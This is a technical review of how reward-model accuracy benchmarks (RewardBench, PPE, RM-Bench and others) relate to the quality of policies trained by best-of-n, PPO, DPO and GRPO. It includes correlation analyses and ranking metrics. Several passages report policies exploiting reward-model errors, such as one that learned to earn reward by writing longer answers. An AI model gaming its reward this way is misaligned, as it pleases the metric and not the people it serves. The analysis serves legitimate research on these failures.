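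A test set can't expose a shortcut that it shares with the training data. *RRM* (2024), a paper on more robust training methods, planted one by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. If the test pairs had the same flaw, a reward model that relied only on the phrase would score 55%, getting that 10% of the pairs right and half of the rest by chance. A model that was 70% accurate on the other pairs would score 73%. *RRM* instead added the phrase to randomly selected answers from another language model and ran best-of-n sampling. The phrase affected the ordinary reward model's choices more than those of a model trained with the paper's method, which is designed to remove such artefacts.

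### When preference and correctness diverge

If preference and correctness benchmarks measured the same quality, they would rank reward models alike. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. It reports scores for 20 generative judges on the preference part of PPE, where people voted, and on pairs made from RewardBench 2, where most labels depend on verifiable faults. The correlation calculated from these scores is about 0.53 across all 20 judges, and about −0.12 among the ten that scored above 90% on RewardBench 2.

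| Judge | RewardBench 2 pairs | PPE preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 93.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 92.6% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85.3% | 60.4% |

Weak judges do badly on both RewardBench 2 and PPE, but among strong judges, higher scores on RewardBench 2 don't go with better predictions of votes. This is partly because the ten strong judges' RewardBench 2 scores span only about three points, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Disagreement between voters also limits PPE scores. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores seven points higher than its successor at predicting votes and two points lower on RewardBench 2.

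Training data can also create a gap between a reward model's score and how well it has learned what people value. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model only on preferences about code and another only on preferences about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). On RM-Bench's code pairs, the code model scored 65.5% and the STEM model 68.5%. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, they scored 54.8% and 66.7%, a difference of about five pairs. The researchers suggest that their annotation guidelines explain these results. The guidelines required annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas both benchmarks test only whether the code works. The code model also scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, the highest of all their models.

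A low score on one of these tests isn't necessarily a fault. A reward model that is good only at judging correctness can help to train a policy on mathematics, but it may be little use in choosing between two accurate explanations when one is much clearer. One that is good only at predicting votes has probably learned the voters' tastes and their oversights. If voters don't run the code, for example, training on its scores could favour code that looks tidy over code that works.

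### Right verdict, wrong reason

A reward model can also pick the better answer for a bad reason. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a short, correct answer about the function of mitochondria scores 1.23 and a long, wrong one scores −0.92. The model might have scored the second answer lower because it was wrong or because it was long, and accuracy can't show which.

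They freeze the reward model and train a small classifier on its internal representation of an answer. If the classifier can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, the representation contains information about harm. On the easier version of this test, UltraRM-13B scored 54.5%, compared with 78.1% for an ordinary chat model of the same size. Another reward model also scored exactly 54.5%, which suggests that in both cases the classifier found nothing useful and always predicted the more common label. Even if the classifier succeeded, the reward model might not use this information when it computes a score.

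Generative reward models write out a rationale, which makes their reasons easier to examine. Lai and colleagues checked these rationales on pairs from HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's preference part. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, write a reference rationale for each pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of human annotators. For the other two datasets, it received only the label and had to explain why that answer was better. Gemini then identified the decisive point in the reference and judged whether the reward model's rationale contained it. If the verdict was right but the point was missing, the paper calls the result "spurious correctness". The stricter score, called the fidelity score, counts only the remaining correct verdicts:

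fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious share of correct verdicts)

| Reward model, on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | Spurious share | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |

The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are almost equal in accuracy. When the researchers used each to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the policy's average benchmark score kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Across all the reward models they used for training, apparently seven, the policy's average score had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with the fidelity score.

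Both correlations are very uncertain because they come from only seven models. Even if the models were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the fidelity score. The models aren't independent, because six of them are versions of two Qwen3 models. Without RRM-32B, whose run collapsed, the published figures give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score, so most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from that one run.

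In two comparisons, the fidelity score also moved in the opposite direction from the policy's average score. Training Qwen3-14B to predict labels lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the average of the policy trained with it rose from 59.1 to 59.4. The same training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's fidelity score by 0.9 points, but its policy's average fell by 0.5. Differences this small could easily be noise.

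The reference rationales are also a weakness. Nobody asked the PPE voters for their reasons, so Gemini's explanation of a vote is a guess. Gemini also judged its own rationales against references it had written, and it has the lowest spurious share of any model on all three datasets. Human judgments agreed closely with Gemini's (an F1 score of 0.90), but the check covered only 53 cases, all with rationales from Qwen3-14B. Even when a model's rationale matches the reference, the model may not have relied on it to reach the verdict.

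### Whose preferences?

Suppose that in every pair, 70% of annotators choose the detailed answer and 30% choose the concise one. Each person might be choosing at random with those odds, or 70% of people might always want detail and 30% never want it. A reward model that always favours detail has an accuracy of 70% against single votes in both cases, but in the second case it is right every time for one group and wrong every time for the other. If the benchmark keeps only the majority label of a large panel, the model's accuracy rises to nearly 100%, and the minority's preference disappears from the data.

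Quality control can remove real disagreement from preference data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3-Preference for agreement because they thought the most contested tasks were too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Keeping only the three most similar ratings removes careless ones, but it can also remove the consistent views of two people out of five.

Benchmark makers could detect consistent minorities without collecting more votes per pair. If the data record which annotator gave each label, and each annotator labels many pairs, they can calculate accuracy for each person or group. In the example, the average would be 70% whether the population was indecisive or had two stable tastes, but individual accuracies would cluster around 70% if people were indecisive and at 0% and 100% if they had stable tastes.

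Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to test individual preferences directly in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions for which an earlier dataset listed what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the answers that avoided the criteria about 4.6 out of 5 for factual quality but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy in any subject, 75.9%, but it may have recognised its own way of following the criteria. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 67% and 72%.

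These scores are surprisingly high given that the reward models had no information about the user in the main test. If the preferences had been purely individual, no model could have done better than 50%. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria partly overlap with what most people like. Raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful, rating them 4.3 to 4.6 compared with about 4.9 for the preferred answers. The benchmark therefore measures a mixture of personal fit and general quality, and a model could score 70% on it without adapting to individual users.

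### The defence that accuracy only predicts choices

One could reasonably reply that accuracy is meant to measure how well a reward model predicts choices, not whether it has learned people's values. A model that predicts 75% of choices does so whether those choices are wise, shallow or based on length. Prediction is useful in itself, for example to estimate which of two chatbots visitors to a website will vote for. A length bias in the model is not a fault in that case if the visitors share it.

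If accuracy is defended as only a measure of how well a reward model predicts people's choices, a score of 75% doesn't show that training on the model's rewards would benefit anyone. That benefit is the usual reason for caring about accuracy, so a developer needs separate evidence of it. The developer also has to say which people and kinds of answer the score covers, because a model that predicts crowdworkers' choices between two chatbots' answers may not predict a doctor's choice between two answers from one policy.

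A high score on most of the common benchmarks doesn't show that the model predicts anyone's choices, because their labels come from checks of correctness or safety, not from people's votes. Someone who cites RM-Bench or JudgeBench as evidence about human preferences still has to show that people prefer the answers that pass those checks.

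## Does higher accuracy lead to better trained models?

More accurate reward models tend to produce better results, but how much better depends on how developers use them. The link is strong in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model only picks from answers the policy has already written. In reinforcement learning, a very inaccurate reward model seriously harms the policy, but among reasonably accurate reward models, higher accuracy often doesn't improve the policy.

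Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) built ten reward models and used each in turn as the ground truth. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PPE, trained a chatbot with each of nine public reward models and asked people to vote on the results. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from best-of-n sampling and PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA chose a reward model for its own language models.

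| Study | Reward models | Method | Ground truth | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different shares of training labels flipped | Best of 1,280 | Another of the ten reward models | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another of the ten reward models | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 public models | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
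| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 (calculated from the published scores) |
| Wang, Lee and colleagues | 4, of different sizes | GRPO | A language-model judge, maths and code tests | Not reported |

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the models, and the other figures are ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

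### Measuring the gain

Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models on the same preference pairs, taken from eight public datasets, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. All ten started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy. They then used each reward model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, or proxies, which gave 90 pairings. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that it orders the same way as the ground-truth model.

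To measure how well a proxy works, Wen and colleagues compare the policy trained on it with a policy trained on the ground truth under identical settings. If G is a policy's average ground-truth reward, then

normalised drop ratio = (G with the proxy − G at the start) / (G with the ground truth − G at the start)

Suppose the starting policy has an average ground-truth reward of 1.0. Training on the ground truth raises it to 3.0, a gain of 2.0, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.5, a gain of 1.5. The ratio is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 0 means that training on the proxy didn't improve the policy, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

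The attainable gain is what the same procedure achieves with the ground truth, which isn't always the largest gain possible. In PPO, a proxy can score above 1 if it trains the policy faster than the ground truth does, as one of Razin and colleagues' learned reward models did early in training. In best-of-n sampling, a proxy can't score above 1, because choosing by the ground truth already gives the best of the n answers.

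### Best-of-n sampling

When each proxy chose the best of 1,280 answers per prompt, the normalised drop ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with accuracy. A developer picking a single reward model would also want to know how often the most accurate proxy gives the best result. For each ground truth, Wen and colleagues ranked the nine proxies by result and took 1 divided by the rank of the most accurate one. The average was 0.63. It would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always came first, and about 0.31 if accuracy were unrelated to the results. There were ten ground truths, so an average of 0.63 means the most accurate proxy came first for three to five of them.

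A simple model shows how much accuracy ought to matter. Suppose, as Wen and colleagues do in their theoretical section, that a proxy's score is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the ground truth, the accuracy is

a = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The highest-scoring answer then achieves, on average, a share ρ of the gain from picking the truly best answer, however large n is. Solving for ρ gives

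share of the attainable gain = sin(π(a − ½))

| Accuracy against the ground truth | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Real reward models depart from this curve. When the ground truth was a reward model trained on 15% flipped labels, choosing from more answers eventually lowered the ground-truth reward for nearly every proxy. The reward hardly fell when the ground truth was a reward model trained on unflipped labels, although the proxies' accuracies were similar in both cases. Independent normal noise can't produce the decline, so the proxies must have made errors that were concentrated among the answers they scored highest, and average accuracy doesn't measure where errors fall.

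Malik and colleagues found an even stronger link in a more realistic setting. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, on seven benchmarks that cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge, instruction following and general reasoning. Average performance on these benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. If the reward models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The team checked the RewardBench 2 prompts against twenty common benchmarks and found no overlap, so shared questions can't explain the result.

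The team deliberately chose a weak language model. They also tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of those models' 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which answer the reward model picked. The correlation of 0.87 therefore describes a setting where that pick matters a lot. Developers whose language model usually answers correctly have less to gain from a more accurate reward model.

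Wen and colleagues also tested public reward models on MT-Bench, a small set of conversations. Each reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each question, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to get better grades, but grades still differed noticeably among models of similar accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning

With PPO, the correlation that Wen and colleagues report drops to 0.61. The average of 1 divided by the rank drops to 0.52, so the most accurate proxy trained the best policy for at most four of the ten ground truths. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten PPO runs, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairings would.

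The estimate isn't very stable either. The main experiment, which has no penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, gives a correlation of 0.61. An appendix repeats the analysis with several penalties and gives 0.48 for no penalty, apparently with the same reward models. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, presumably because the policy stayed closer to its original answers. But the most accurate proxy ranked lower on average than it did without a penalty, so the higher correlation didn't make it easier to pick the best reward model.

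Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on their nine benchmarks. Results differed greatly between groups of reward models.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, trained on similar prompts to those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
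| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, the reward models' accuracies span 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Part of the reason may be that the paper reports the best intermediate version of each policy over several training settings. This leaves out the later stages of training, when a policy has had the most time to exploit a reward model's errors.

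The three Llama-based reward models have the highest accuracy and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them barely improves the policy. Their training data isn't the cause, because Tulu-based reward models trained on the same data all produced policies that scored above 59. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, so even a small mismatch between reward model and policy can hurt PPO. With a weaker drift penalty, the Llama-based reward models still produced worse policies than the Tulu-based ones.

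The cause of this effect is less clear. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, or from related models. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's writing style instead of better answers, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models from Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes and used them in GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The RewardBench score rose from 92.0 for the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters) to 95.2 for the largest (72 billion), which is about 40% fewer errors. The largest also produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a set of hard user questions scored by a language-model judge, when scores were adjusted for style. That policy scored about three points higher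 on a mathematics competition test than the one trained with the smallest reward model, but the two scored almost the same on code.

The policy trained with the smallest reward model did much worse after the adjustment for style, because it had learned to earn reward by writing longer answers. The larger reward models in this series were also more accurate, so either size or accuracy could explain the better results. In Wang, Lee and colleagues' wider experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always train the best policy. They suspect that differences between RewardBench scores above 90 matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model.

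Other work from 2025 and 2026 found lower correlations between accuracy and training results. The correlation was 0.37 for the generative judges in *R-Align*, between −0.28 and 0.42 in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiments, and no more than 0.4 for any version of accuracy that Shang and colleagues tried.

### A vote on nine chatbots

Of the four studies, only the one by Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. The team took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and 1,000 from two knowledge and mathematics tests, and sampled 16 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nine public reward models each scored the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. For six days in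 September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on answers from these nine copies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model had written each answer.

The 12,190 votes gave each chatbot an Arena score. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy, PPE preference | Accuracy, PPE correctness | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
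|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

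The best and worst chatbots are 44 points apart, so people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of votes. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points, so five of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement over the untrained chatbot.

Accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores better than the other measures. The paper's main correlation is 0.77, although the overall accuracies in its table give 0.71. The correctness accuracies give about 0.60. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the scores slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit its reward model on any kind of prompt where the model is weak.

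RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The team had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the range was narrow, and the small differences within it may reflect how closely developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. The correlation therefore doesn't show that skill on RewardBench harms training.

This experiment favours accuracy in one respect. DPO used only a reward model's ranking of 16 existing answers, so the size of the scores didn't matter and the policy couldn't find new answers that the reward model overrates. This made the experiment more like best-of-n sampling than PPO. A mismatch between reward model and policy also mattered less than in Malik and colleagues' experiment, since InternLM2-7B-Reward came third even though it isn't built on Llama.

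### Why the correlations differ

The range of reward models in a study has a large effect on its correlation. Malik and colleagues' published scores give very different answers depending on which reward models are included:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
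| All except the three trained on flipped labels | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine that match the policy and its prompts | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The 0.72 correlation for PPO depends almost entirely on one reward model, which scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 because it had learned to prefer wrong answers. It shows that such a reward model ruins a policy, which was already expected. The −0.72 correlation is just as misleading if read as a general rule. It arose because the mismatched reward models happened to have high scores.

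The same thing happens with the original RewardBench, where all five mismatched reward models score above 87 and all nine matched ones score below 86. Across these fourteen models, the correlation between RewardBench score and PPO results is about −0.8. A hidden difference between groups of reward models could also have produced the negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found.

Wen and colleagues' additional experiments also show the effect of range. They trained one series of reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another on one tenth, two tenths and so on of the same data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well in the second series, probably because its reward models were so alike.

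The choice of ground truth also affects how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. A simulated ground truth removes annotator noise and measures accuracy against the same standard later used to judge the policy. Wen and colleagues' proxies also shared a starting model and most of their training labels with the ground truth, and differed from it mainly through random errors. Public reward models have systematic faults, such as a bias toward long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit. If test labels and human voters share that bias, both accuracy and the final votes will look good. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlations with preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness accuracy didn't change.

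Stronger optimisation tends to weaken the link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained model, because it moves the policy further from the answers used to measure accuracy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and 6.2 for the best of 1,280. PPO without a penalty on this divergence has no such limit.

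To find which answers make accuracy most informative, Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by ground-truth reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-n sampling when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from below it. It best predicted the results of PPO when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO pushing the policy further towards high-reward answers, so the reward model has to be reliable there. A benchmark that pairs good answers with terrible ones doesn't test whether the reward model is reliable among high-reward answers.

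The quality of the test answers mattered more than which language model had written them. For PPO, taking all the answers from the policy itself gave a correlation of 0.65, against 0.61 with RewardBench's original answers, a difference within the uncertainty. For best-of-n, it lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64.

Accuracy also predicts policy performance better when both are measured on the same prompts. Wen and colleagues used the same RewardBench prompts for both in their main experiment, but a developer with new tasks can't count on such a match. As the researchers replaced more of the prompts in the accuracy test with paraphrases or new prompts of the same kind, the PPO correlation steadily weakened. The best-of-n correlation was less affected by paraphrases.

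Accuracy on a subject also tracks the gain on that subject more closely in best-of-n than in PPO. In best-of-n, the gain on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other subject. In PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. This may be because PPO trains on all subjects at once, so progress or damage in one can affect another.

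A related problem arises when the policy's training prompts are unfamiliar to the reward model. This may explain the weaker results of the two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained only on Skywork's data. Wang, Lee and colleagues report that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's own training data. They also removed mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered scores on a mathematics test by about two points. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, most of the DPO prompts came from Chatbot Arena, as did the PPE preference pairs and the final voters, so the three matched more closely than they will for most developers.

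### How little nine models settle

Fisher's transformation is the usual way to find the uncertainty of a correlation r. It converts r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(N − 3) for N independent cases. For r = 0.77 and nine reward models, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95, so accuracy could predict human votes very well or poorly.

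The interval also assumes that the nine reward models are a random sample, which they aren't. The two Athene models, which come from the same developer, have the highest preference accuracies and Arena scores. Without them, the correlation between overall preference accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick, the paper's first author, also led the work on Athene. That is another reason to repeat the test with different reward models, though it doesn't invalidate the votes.

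Choosing the best measure after seeing the results makes its correlation look better than it is. Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measure and subject. With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If none of the combinations had predictive value, you would still expect one or two to exceed 0.67 by chance. Accuracy predicted well in several categories, which makes pure chance less likely, but those categories share many of the same votes, so they aren't independent tests.

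Narrowing the interval around 0.77 to about 0.65–0.85 would take nearly 70 reward models, each with its own training run and enough votes to rate the result. Most studies have so few reward models because each one takes this much work. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference between a correlation of 0.77 in one paper, based on nine reward models, and 0.37 in another, based on seven.

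### Gaps of two points and of twenty

In Frick and colleagues' table, small differences in preference accuracy did not predict which reward model produced the higher-rated chatbot. The nine reward models form 36 pairs. In 12 of those pairs, the accuracies are no more than two points apart, and the more accurate reward model produced the higher-rated chatbot in 6. In the 24 pairs with a larger gap, it did so in 21, although 14 of those 21 include an Athene model. PPE has about 16,000 votes, enough to keep the sampling error of each accuracy well below a point, but on a typical benchmark with 2,000 preference pairs, a two-point gap may be only sampling error.

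Under the simple noise model, raising accuracy against the ground truth from 70% to 72% increases the share of the attainable gain that best-of-n sampling achieves from 59% to 64%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 92% increases that share from 95% to 97%. These improvements are worth having if nothing has to be given up for them, but differences in where the reward models make their errors could easily outweigh them. Someone choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning can treat two models whose accuracies differ by two points as equally good, and give more weight to which one matches the policy and its prompts.

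A gap of twenty points is strong evidence for best-of-n sampling. In the noise model, going from 60% to 80% raises the share of the attainable gain from 31% to 81%, and in Malik and colleagues' data the reward models with very low scores also picked clearly worse answers. For reinforcement learning, the starting point matters. Moving from a RewardBench 2 score of 42 to about 60 improved the trained policy by three or four points, but moving from 50 to 69 brought nothing. (Twenty points mean less on RewardBench 2 than on ordinary pairs, because its chance level is mostly 25% instead of 50%.)

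A reward model can score over twenty points higher on accuracy than another and still train a worse policy if it doesn't suit that policy. A policy trained with a Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9 reached 54.5, while the same policy reached 60.2 with a Tulu-based one that scored 49.8. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to apply the top reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own family, rather than download the top reward model itself. Developers who do this can use accuracy to reject failed versions, then compare the rest in short training runs.

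## Do measures that rank more than two responses work better?

Ranking several answers to the same prompt predicts training results slightly better than comparing two, mostly because it produces more comparisons per prompt. Ranking whole language models by their average scores predicted almost nothing in the one study that checked it against human votes on trained chatbots.

### One prompt, five answers

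Suppose a prompt has five answers, and the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, E. These form ten pairs. Kendall's tau depends only on how many of them the reward model orders correctly, since it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one when no scores are equal. Spearman's rho uses positions instead. If d is the difference between an answer's true position and the position the reward model gives it, and n is the number of answers,

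ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and random orders average 0.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from search engine research, gives more weight to the top of the list. Each answer gets points for its true quality, here from 4 for A down to 0 for E. NDCG divides those points by log₂(position + 1), so a good answer counts for less the lower it is placed. The final value is the sum of these discounted points divided by the same sum for the true order.

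| | Order | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | B, C, A, D, E | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| Model 2 | A, B, E, C, D | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Reversed order | E, D, C, B, A | 0% | −1 | −1 | 0.61 |

Models 1 and 2 each reverse two pairs and have the same accuracy, tau and rho. But Model 1 ranks the best answer, A, third, so best-of-5 sampling would return B. Model 2 overrates the worst answer but still ranks A first, so best-of-5 sampling would return A. Only NDCG gives Model 2 a higher score.

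NDCG values look high even for poor rankings. Random orders of these five answers have an average NDCG of 0.81. When Ma and colleagues compared their benchmark's ranking of reward models with the ranking by best-of-n results, NDCG was 0.92 but Spearman's rho was 0.26.

Some benchmarks, such as *PRMB* and *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to different preferences, also report how often the best answer beats all the others. Models can rank differently on this measure. On *PRMB*'s pairs, the language-model judge DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 78.0% and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 86.5%. When the reference reply has to beat four others, the judge scores 73.4% and the reward model 67.0%. The reversal may come partly from the format, since the judge picks from the candidates directly while the reward model scores each one alone.

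### More answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues tested which measure best predicts the result of optimising against a reward model. They used the ten reward models that were each used in turn as ground truth, prepared five answers per prompt, and calculated each measure's Spearman correlation with the normalised drop ratio.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
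| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Share of the best-of-5 gain | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| ECE | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Every measure that uses all five answers, except expected calibration error (ECE), does a little better than accuracy on one pair, but the difference is often within the error bars. The error bars are also too narrow, because they include the variation over 64 random draws of the test answers but not the larger uncertainty from having only ten reward models.

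Measuring accuracy on all ten pairs of the five answers, instead of on one pair, gives about two thirds of the gain from switching to Kendall's tau. The remaining third is unexpected because, without ties, tau is just accuracy rescaled, so both measures must rank the reward models identically. This small difference can only come from details such as tied scores or different random draws. Tau on five answers is therefore pairwise accuracy over more pairs, which makes the estimate less noisy.

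Giving more weight to the top answer brought no clear benefit, even for best-of-n sampling, where only the top answer matters. NDCG did about as well there as accuracy on all ten pairs, and the best-of-5 measure scored 0.01 higher, which is within the error bars. One possible reason is that the best of five answers is, on average, better than only about 83% of the policy's answers, whereas Wen and colleagues' best-of-n picked one answer out of 1,280. A top-weighted measure on five answers doesn't test the reward model on answers that extreme, and it also uses less of the data because it gives less weight to the rest of the list.

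Chatterjee's ξ has the highest correlations, but its lead is well within the error bars. It sorts the answers by true reward and adds up the sizes of the jumps in the reward model's ranks from one answer to the next. A perfectly reversed ranking has the same jumps as a perfect one, so ξ gives both the same value. This was not a problem here because all ten reward models' rankings were broadly correct, but a benchmark that relied on ξ could not detect a reward model that had learned its preferences backwards.

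For best-of-n, picking the proxy with the best expected calibration error (ECE) worked little better than picking one at random. It gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.36, compared with about 0.31 for a random pick. This isn't surprising, since best-of-n doesn't depend on calibration.

The choice of test answers seems to have mattered more than the choice of measure. RewardBench's original pairs, with one comparison per prompt, predicted best-of-n results better than anything in the table (0.75). But they predicted PPO results worse than everything in it except ECE (0.61).

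### What a full ranking costs

To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues first fixed the total number of answers in the test set. With 5,000 answers, a benchmark can have 2,500 prompts with two answers each, which gives 2,500 pairs, or 1,000 prompts with five answers each, which gives 10,000 pairs. Test sets with more answers per prompt generally predicted results better than those with more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The correlation levelled off beyond a few thousand answers. The advantage also held when Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct replaced Llama as the policy.

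This comparison suits benchmarks where labels are nearly free because a program or a larger reward model supplies them. Human labelling is slower. Sorting five answers by comparing them in pairs takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, so 7,000 human comparisons can cover 7,000 prompts with two answers each or about 1,000 with five.

Wen and colleagues therefore also fixed the number of comparisons. They had simulated annotators sort the answers, making mistakes with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model. For best-of-n, more answers per prompt still helped, but when the number of comparisons was small, the benefit faded quickly as the number of answers grew. For PPO, more answers gave no significant advantage.

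Annotator mistakes are one reason the benefit is smaller. A simulated annotator picks the better of two responses 88% of the time if their rewards differ by 1. To sort five responses spaced 1 apart correctly, the annotator must get all four comparisons between neighbours right, which happens at most 0.88⁴ = 60% of the time. Sorting also infers some labels from other comparisons. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, A is ranked above C without a direct comparison, so one mistake can produce several wrong labels.

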